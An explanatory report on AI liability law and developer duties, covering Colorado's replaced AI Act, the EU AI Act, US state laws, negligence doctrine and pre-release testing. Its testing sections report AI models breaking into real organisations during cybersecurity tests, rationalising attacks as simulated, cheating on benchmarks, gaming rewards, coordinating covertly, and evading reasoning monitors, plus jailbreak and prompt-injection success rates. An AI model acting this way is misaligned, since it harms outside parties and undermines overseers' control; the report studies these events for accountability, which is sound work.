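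Governor Jared Polis signed the Act but complained of its "complex compliance regime", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts. Industry called the Act too burdensome. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points to a contradiction in the Act, which regulated decisions about finance and health care but exempted many of the banks and health organisations that make them.

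Legislators postponed the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block the Act, raising six constitutional claims that rest mainly on free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The US Justice Department joined the case with its own equal protection claim, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

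Senators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and it passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old Act was due to start.

| | 2024 Act (SB 24-205) | 2026 Act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision about someone | Automated tools with more than a minimal influence on such a decision |
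| Duty of reasonable care | Yes, separately for developers and deployers | No |
| What developers tell deployers | Uses, limits, training data, test methods and steps against bias | Uses, limits, categories of training data, instructions for use and human review |
| Deployer's internal work | Risk programme, yearly impact assessment and yearly review | Keep records for three years |
| After an adverse decision | Give the main reasons; offer correction and appeal | Explain the tool's role within 30 days; offer correction and human review |
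| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Reward for good practice | Presumption of reasonable care; defence for following standards | Usually 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |
| Start date | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

The new Act still gives companies reasons to be careful. It divides liability for discrimination under existing state law according to each party's fault, and it voids contract terms that shift that liability. If the Toronto company's tool scores older applicants lower and the Denver retailer used it as intended, the company is liable for its share. If the retailer used the tool to choose whom to dismiss, which the company never intended, the retailer is liable. Goodwin expects both parties to keep testing and documenting their systems so they can prove they took reasonable care.

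That seems plausible for large employers with legal departments. But it depends on rejected applicants discovering that software disadvantaged them, whereas the 2024 Act would have required deployers to look for discrimination even if no one complained.

The attorney general may not be able to enforce the 2026 Act as soon as it takes effect. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge granted a joint request from xAI, the Justice Department and the attorney general to pause the case, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. The order protects companies from enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. It covers replacement laws from the same legislative session.

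The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) appears to give xAI 28 days to file, starting only when Colorado adopts its final regulations, although Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as setting a deadline of 11 June. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October. The suspension binds only the attorney general, so a rejected applicant could still sue under existing discrimination law.

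The regulations are contested too. The Colorado Attorney General's office published draft rules on 11 August, scheduled a hearing for 26 October and must adopt final rules before the new year, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replies in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations want stronger rules.

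### Roles and dates under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns each role a list of duties rather than a general duty of reasonable care. Most of these duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices.

A **provider** develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems must manage "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. This is close to what negligence law requires. Providers must also check their training data, document the system, supply instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and, before selling it, assess whether it conforms to the Act.

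A **deployer** uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using the system, public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score people's credit, must also assess its effect on fundamental rights.

**Makers of general-purpose models** must document their models for regulators and for the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. Makers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

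Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, in three situations. This would happen to the Dublin retailer if it put its own brand on the CV-ranking tool, substantially modified the tool, or ranked applicants with a general chatbot that was not sold for recruitment.

The original provider normally has to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A retailer that ignored such a restriction would therefore have to produce all the documentation required of a provider without the information needed to write it. Staff can put a deployer in this position by finding a new use for a chatbot, so a careful deployer checks which uses the developer permits before approving a new task.

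The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
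| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

A system put on the market before the Act's high-risk duties start to apply to systems of its kind is mostly exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A deployer that buys just before that date could therefore receive a tool that was never built to meet the Act's requirements, and should ask the seller whether it meets them.

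### Frontier models and companion chatbots

Like Colorado, California and New York each drafted a duty of care for AI companies and then dropped it. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In 2025 New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, which at first prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that it would be amended, and the amendments removed the prohibition.

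California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on transparency. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500m, must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation by a large developer.

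California's SB 53 imposes no general duty of care. In its findings, though, the legislature wrote that it intended to increase transparency, and that collective safety would also depend on developers taking due care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. A plaintiff can't sue for breach of a finding, but could cite it to show that the risks were well known. The plaintiff could also compare a developer's conduct with the framework it published. A developer that promised to test for a danger and then didn't would struggle to argue that the test was impractical.

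The amended RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 and applies from 1 January 2027. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, Illinois's new Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires annual independent audits, which would go further than the other two laws.

California's SB 243 is much more specific. It has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and meet users' social needs. Operators must make clear that the chatbot isn't human wherever a reasonable person could be misled. To run it, they must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Unusually among these laws,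 SB 243 lets an injured user sue for the larger of actual damages and $1,000 per violation.

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to estimate users' ages and guard against simulated emotional dependence in teenagers.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would set a national standard of care for AI developers. It would let people sue a developer in federal court for failing to take reasonable care in designing an AI system or failing to give adequate warnings. Deployers would face the same liability if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it.

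### What NIST and ISO ask for

Most of these laws leave companies to work out how to manage risk, and many companies turn to two voluntary documents. One of them, the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The Denver retailer would put a named person in charge of the CV-ranking tool (govern) and write down what the tool is for and whom it could harm (map). It would then compare how the tool scores different groups of applicants (measure) and decide whether to fix any problems, accept them or stop using the tool (manage).

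ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The retailer would adopt a policy, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls from a list in the standard's annex and justify any it left out. It would also audit itself regularly and report the results to senior managers. An outside auditor can certify compliance with the standard, while NIST offers no certificate for its framework.

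Neither document sets a maximum error rate. A hospital could hold an ISO certificate and still use a scan-reading tool that misses too many tumours, so a certificate is better evidence that its holder is organised than that the system is safe.

Few laws give companies a legal advantage for following standards. Colorado's 2024 Act would have given them a defence, but the 2026 Act does not. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework. The EU AI Act presumes that a high-risk system conforms if its provider follows the EU's harmonised standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, but that alone does not make it a harmonised one.

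### How written rules affect a negligence claim

In most American states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse can establish breach by itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. The classic case is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), in which a buggy travelling at night without lights collided with a car. New York's highest court held that the unexcused failure to carry legally required lights was negligence in itself, not merely evidence of it. The car's driver still had to show that the missing lights contributed to the collision.

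The statute must also have been meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred and to protect the type of person who was harmed. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had ignored an order to carry animals in pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the claim failed because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading, not to keep animals from being washed overboard.

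The same reasoning would help the family of a user who died by suicide after a chatbot operator failed to adopt the protocol that SB 243 requires, but not a user who lost money on the chatbot's investment tips. Vague statutes add little, because if a law merely tells developers to be reasonable, the jury must still decide what was reasonable. States differ in how much weight they give a breach. California presumes negligence unless the defendant rebuts the presumption, while some other states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence. English courts ask whether Parliament meant to let individuals sue over the breach. If it didn't, the breach is at most evidence of carelessness.

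Breaking a statute hurts a defendant's case more than complying with it helps. Courts usually treat a statute as a minimum, so a company can obey every rule and still be negligent if it ignores a danger that the rules don't address. Posting every notice that Colorado requires won't excuse the Denver retailer if it knows the tool is faulty.

Federal law can block some negligence claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that most state-law claims over a medical device's safety fail if the device went through the FDA's full premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had refused the same protection to devices that the FDA clears because they are similar to existing ones. The FDA has cleared most AI medical devices by this easier route, so clearance probably won't protect the maker of the scan-reading tool from a negligence claim.

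### The case for and against safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it takes specified steps. The protection may be complete immunity, a defence that the company must prove, or a presumption that the company took reasonable care, as in Colorado's 2024 Act.

Supporters value certainty, because a small developer can follow a list of precautions more easily than it can predict what a jury will think of its testing in five years' time. If following the list reduces its legal risk, the developer has a reason to pay for precautions it might otherwise skip. Ohio has applied this idea to cybersecurity since 2018. A company there has a defence to negligence claims over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework.

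But a list covers only the precautions its drafters thought of. In the fifty-hospital example, checking the outputs that the tool flagged as uncertain cost each hospital $5,000 and prevented $24,000 of harm. Suppose a safe harbour required local validation but didn't mention checking. A hospital that validated the tool would be immune even if it skipped the checks, so it could save $5,000 and leave patients to bear the extra harm. The problem is worse for AI because systems change faster than legislators amend statutes. Large companies also have the staff to sit on standards committees, and may steer the standards towards precautions they already take.

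From 1996, Michigan gave drug makers near-complete immunity from product liability suits over FDA-approved drugs, even when patients had suffered serious harm. Legislators repealed the protection in 2023.

A rebuttable presumption resolves much of this objection, because companies benefit from following the list but a claimant can still show that they ignored a danger they knew about. It works best if the list requires test results as well as paperwork and a regulator updates it often. Colorado's version might have provided evidence of whether companies would take more care under such a rule, but legislators repealed it before it took effect.

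California is trying a different approach to verification. Mills reports that under SB 813, enacted in 2026, the state will certify independent organisations to check AI companies' safety claims. An early version of the bill would have given developers who passed these checks a defence against injury claims. Outside checks would make a safe harbour more credible if the organisations could not win business by being lenient.

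## Developers: testing before release

Developers mostly have to decide for themselves which tests to run and what result is good enough. The best time to test is before release, when they can still change the system easily and, in principle, nobody outside the company is exposed to it.

### From a list of uses to a decision

The maker of the scan-reading tool would start by listing how people are likely to use and misuse it. Radiologists will read adult chest scans with it. Some hospitals will try it on children or on images from old scanners, and some tired doctors will accept its output without checking it. A foundation model developer needs a much longer list, which includes attempts to get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

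The company then writes down a pass mark for each test before anyone sees a result. Suppose it decides that the tool must find 90% of small tumours, and the tool finds 86%. Managers then have to fix the tool or explain in writing why they released it anyway. Without a pass mark, a team with a launch date to meet might well decide that 86% is good enough.

Capability tests measure what the system can do, including dangerous things its developers never intended. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems test the safeguards by attacking the system as a malicious user would. Developers should also break down their results by group, because a tool that finds 92% of small tumours overall may find only 70% in patients with scarred lungs.

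When a test fails, the developer fixes the system and tests it again. A fix can mean discarding work. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The retest should cover everything, because a fix can break something else, and should use new cases, because the developer has by then tuned the system to the old ones.

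Finally, someone with the authority to stop the release decides whether to release the system, release it in stages or hold it back, and records the decision, the reasons and the remaining faults. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in the summer of 2026 while it re-examined its safety practices.

Such a record could help a plaintiff, so a lawyer might advise the developer against testing too thoroughly. Following that advice is risky, because a court can judge the developer by what a sensible maker's tests would have shown. Ramakrishnan still worries about the incentive and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate their models' risks properly.

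### What each developer can test

A foundation model developer can switch off the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them. It can also compare versions, rerun a model from a chosen point with altered evidence, and examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic used the last two methods in a September 2026 assessment of why its Claude models had attacked real organisations during tests. But a developer can't test the thousands of products that other companies will build with its model.

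An application developer can test the finished product on its actual task, with the product's own instructions, data and intended users. The developer usually can't remove the underlying model's safeguards, check whether the test cases appear in the training data or find out whether the model has dangerous skills that the product never uses. The developer also has to retest the product when the supplier updates the model.

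Model developers and application developers can't substitute each other's test results for their own, because the software around a model can change its behaviour enormously. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model would compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise. The rate of such behaviour could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. An application developer that replaces those with its own can't assume it will get the same protection. Neither company's tests can replace a deployer's local validation.

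### What a clean record proves

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a fraction p of its conversations. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one failure in 1,000 uses. If people use the chatbot ten million times a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show it. To bring the bound down to ten failures a day, the developer would need three million clean trials. It might manage that if a program can grade the answers, but not if a radiologist has to check each one.

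The bound is much weaker for small groups. If 2% of the 3,000 trials involved patients with scarred lungs, the developer has only 60 clean trials for them, and the bound is 5%.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. Someone who checked 3,000 of those runs at random would have had an 88% chance of missing all six.

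All these calculations assume independent trials, but trials in AI tests often aren't independent. Testers may take 100 scenarios and write 30 versions of each. If all the versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the 3,000 trials count as only 100 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 3%. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs were repeats of one exercise, and the same organisation was attacked in all four.

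Runs can also influence each other. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, all in 10 of those runs. One agent left accounts and files behind, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, agents were supposed to work separately but set up an improvised message board and shared what they had learned.

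The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. This assumption fails for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. If one request in a million gets past the safeguards, an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it with others.

### How well safeguards hold

For this reason, red-teamers often measure how much work an attack takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that in this case would get a model to answer most forbidden requests about biological weapons. They needed about 10 minutes to find one for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. They got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

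Anthropic's researchers had a similar experience with filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited outsiders to attack a prototype. Over an estimated 3,000 hours, none of the 183 people who tried found a single technique that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. It cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but used about 24% more computing power and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic opened that version to the public for a week, 339 people attacked it, and four got through all eight levels.

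These figures are unusually useful for the Hand formula because they give both the burden of a safeguard and part of its benefit. A 24% rise in computing costs seems clearly worth paying to keep weapons advice from most people who want it, but would be harder to justify to block mild profanity.

A developer that publishes only the success rate of a single attack attempt can greatly understate the danger from a persistent attacker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the report it published with the model, gives success rates for attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. One attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, but at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted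 repeated attacks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, similarly concludes that harmful answers have become harder to obtain but that users can still sometimes get them. No developer has an unbreakable safeguard, so reasonable care can't require one. A developer should know roughly how much effort its safeguards withstand and compare that with what an attacker could gain. For example, a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break will deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group.

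Some newer safeguards monitor the model itself for harmful behaviour. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents and found that the filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all of them. A second system, which blocks dangerous actions by coding agents, would have stopped two. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident, because the reasoning included a persuasive argument that the model's surroundings were simulated. OpenAI reports better results from its reasoning monitors, but it had improved them using what it learned from the incident, so they may do worse on the next one.

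### Why good results can mislead

A benchmark is **contaminated** when the system has already seen the answers. If scans from the same patients appear in both the training and test data, a diagnostic tool may look better than it is. AI agents can also look up the answers during a test. While working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, some of OpenAI's models reached the internet and read the benchmark's paper and code. Most of those models obtained the correct answer by cheating, and OpenAI's grading program didn't check how they got it. A developer should therefore read a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones.

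**Models that recognise a test** may behave differently in it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now recognise tests more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The usual fear is that a model will behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. The opposite problem arose in Anthropic's incidents, where Claude Mythos 5 justified attacks on real systems by insisting that the systems were simulated.

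When Anthropic recreated that situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. The 30% could therefore overstate how often they would take such an action in a real environment. But Mythos 5 had also said that its surroundings were simulated when they were real, so a developer can't dismiss the result.

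**Rushed schedules** leave less time to find and fix faults. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI rushed its safety tests, which remains disputed, but Anthropic has described a similar problem in its own training. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the practice tasks from which models learn, faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

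Testing a model in conditions unlike real use can hide problems or exaggerate them. Anthropic's harmful runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so a ten-minute test would have been unlikely to reveal the same behaviour. The company's pre-release checks gave no warning, and it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. But testers also often switch off safeguards to measure a model's full ability, which exaggerates what an ordinary customer could make it do.

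### When the test itself causes harm

In 2026 at least five organisations running cybersecurity tests found that the models under test had acted against outsiders. Anthropic and Google used test environments from the same contractor, Irregular. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) gives Google's account, and Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) adds that the model reportedly retrieved no information. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

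| Tester | How models reached outside systems | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internet access left open by mistake | Broke into real systems in seven runs, making up four incidents |
| Google | Apparently the same kind of mistake | Guessed login details and entered three companies' systems |
| Meta | Configuration error | Hacked one company |
| OpenAI | Models exploited unknown software flaws | Ran code on 41 servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and copied private code |
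| AISI | Testers allowed internet access on purpose | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project |

Anthropic's models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but they did. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used a security company's stolen credentials to get into its database.

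In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had arguably been reasonable to think that everything was simulated. It reran Mythos 5 with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

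Anthropic also withdrew some of its reassurance about a newer research model, which had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. In most reruns, the model continued the attack. The one good outcome was very weak evidence of how the model would usually behave, as a single clean trial would be.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after its AI Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. In early December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January, but its spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic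 replies as probes loom*).

The EU's AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. Negligence law has no general exemption for research. A company whose servers a model has damaged can argue that the tester was careless, whether or not anyone sold the model. The type of loss would be an obstacle, because courts often reject claims for purely financial harm.

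American officials have also responded. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal standards on testing and containment. Neither action is a finding of fault.

### Precautions that were available and cheap

Before each run, someone could have checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. The check takes minutes, and Anthropic accepts that careful validation would have helped to expose the problem sooner. A court applying the Hand formula would probably find it hard to excuse skipping the check. Hiring Irregular to build the environment does little to excuse Anthropic, which chose to run a model with its safeguards off and could have asked for proof that the environment was isolated.

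Writing clear instructions takes even less effort. Anthropic's prompts told the model that it had no internet access but didn't say which systems it could attack. Its new rules for outside testers require every prompt to set out the permitted targets and actions. They also recommend telling the model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. That instruction still makes sense if the model turns out to have access.

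Testers can also make sure that each task has a solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. AISI found that some of its prompts wrongly suggested there was no permitted way to succeed. Neither finding proves that impossible tasks cause misconduct, and some AISI agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed. But removing impossible tasks, or rewarding a model for reporting them, takes little work compared with investigating a break-in.

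OpenAI had already built monitors that read its models' reasoning, but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Extending an existing monitor costs much less than inventing one, though computing and staff time still count towards the burden of the precaution.

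OpenAI's models escaped through previously unknown flaws, which a developer can't be expected to fix in advance. The company's response to warnings is harder to defend. In late May, a team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. By July, the general danger was foreseeable even if the particular flaws were not. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind an alert of the highest severity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

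AISI allowed internet access because a realistic test needed it, and describes its set-up as common practice. That is relevant evidence but not a complete defence, and it did not save the tugboat owner in *The T.J. Hooper* from liability. AISI admits that it didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. The unauthorised actions took place from 25 to 28 July, just after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. AISI had little time to redesign the test in those few days, but it may have had time to pause it. To its credit, it ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting harm.

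### Models that never leave the company

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a rule requiring testing before release would not have applied to it. Developers also use their strongest models to write code and run experiments, sometimes with access to systems that customers can't reach. Kierans and colleagues warn that a company may use models this way for long periods without regulators' knowledge, and that human oversight may diminish as the models help build their successors.

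Product liability is a poor fit for harm from a developer's internal use of a model, and Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the activities it may not cover. Ordinary negligence law still applies. California's SB 53 also fills part of the gap by requiring large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use in their published frameworks and to send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state.

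Developers should start taking precautions in internal use when a model first receives tools or network access, even if it is still being trained. At that point they can run a first set of tests, limit what the model can access and decide who may stop it. They should repeat the tests when the model becomes more capable or gains new permissions.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluation that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, it requires this for every internal or external task with tools. Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal work by agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default.

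These measures are expensive. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold. Reasonable care wouldn't require anything comparable from a small company that adapts someone else's model for one task. But a developer that gives an untested model the ability to attack computer networks creates risks for people who have never heard of it and can do little to protect themselves.

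## Developers: documentation, instructions and warnings

A developer that tests its system well learns where the system fails, but other people decide where to use it. The maker of the scan-reading tool may know that it overlooks small tumours in scarred lungs, but only the hospital knows how many of its patients have scarred lungs, and only the radiologist can order another scan. Telling them about this weakness is often the developer's cheapest precaution, because it has already paid for the tests. But a warning prevents harm only if somebody reads it, understands it and can act on it.

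### What each audience needs

An application developer needs to know what a foundation model is bad at, what its safeguards cover and when the supplier will replace the version it built on, so that it can decide whether the model suits its product and what to test for itself. Developers often don't get this information. The FDA's proposed master files would inform the regulator, but not necessarily the company building the device.

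A deployer needs to know how closely the developer's tests resembled its own work before deciding whether to buy the product, which cases to use it for and how much to supervise it. The American College of Radiology's *Who Is Responsible and Liable* calls for details of how a tool was trained and validated, including the number of institutions and the types of scanner. A hospital with an unusual scanner can then see that the published accuracy may not apply to it.

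Users need much less information than deployers, but they need it while they are using the tool. A radiologist with ninety scans to read won't open a manual, so a note beside the image that the tool is unreliable on scarred lungs is more useful than the same note on page 40 of the manual. A consumer needs a warning in plain words that includes something they can do, such as call a helpline.

Many developers publish a model card with each model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed the model card as a short document that gives a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups and conditions. A system card also covers the safeguards and software around the model. System cards for leading models can run to more than a hundred pages, which suits researchers but not a hospital's purchasing department, so a careful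 developer writes separate documents for different readers.

### Statements that a deployer can act on

Useful documentation covers at least the six subjects below. The examples are invented.

| Subject | Vague statement | Statement a hospital can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | "Supports radiologists" | "For adult chest scans. Do not use on children" |
| Error rates | "Highly accurate" | "Finds 92% of small tumours, but 70% in scarred lungs (42 of 60)" |
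| Data | "Trained on diverse data" | "Trained on scans from 12 hospitals and three makes of scanner" |
| Known failures | "May make mistakes" | "Often misses tumours behind the heart" |
| Oversight | "A professional should review outputs" | "A radiologist should first read flagged scans without seeing the tool's answer" |
| Changes | "We regularly improve our product" | "Version 3.2 flags fewer scans. Repeat your local tests before installing it" |

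The error rates by group matter because hospitals have different patients. Suppose a tenth of the tumours in the developer's test were in scarred lungs. The tool must then have found about 94% of the others to reach 92% overall. At a hospital near a former coal mine, where four in ten tumours are in scarred lungs, it would miss about 15 tumours in every hundred instead of 8. A hospital that had seen only the overall figure would have no reason to expect this.

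The small number of cases also makes the estimate imprecise. With 42 successes in 60 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 80%. A hospital that treats many such patients should therefore test the tool on more of them.

Documentation can include too much. A list of two hundred remote dangers can hide the three that matter, and details of a safeguard's weaknesses can help an attacker. Developers can reduce this risk of attack by giving sensitive details only to customers who need them.

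### What developers must write down

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must cover

- the system's intended purpose;
- its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them;
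- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the input data it needs;
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance;
- human oversight measures, maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

This is close to the right-hand column of the table. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves providers some room to omit results by group, but a provider that knew of a gap as large as the one for scarred lungs would struggle to defend leaving it out.

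Makers of general-purpose models must prepare one set of documents for regulators and another for companies that build on their models. The second set covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs, what is needed to integrate the model, and the type and origin of its data. It must give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. But the Act's list of minimum contents doesn't include error rates, and makers of the riskiest models must record their evaluation results in the set for regulators. A software company that wants to know how often a model misreads an image may have to ask for the figure in its contract or measure it. Makers of open-source models are mostly exempt from preparing either set unless their models pose systemic risk.

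Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's duty of reasonable care, sets out what developers must tell deployers from 1 January 2027. The Toronto company must tell the Denver retailer about the intended uses of its CV-ranking tool, known harmful or inappropriate uses, the categories of training data as far as it knows them, and circumstances in which nobody should use the tool. It must explain how to monitor the tool and how a person should review its output. It must also supply what the retailer needs to explain a rejection to an applicant, and tell the retailer if it withholds any of this.

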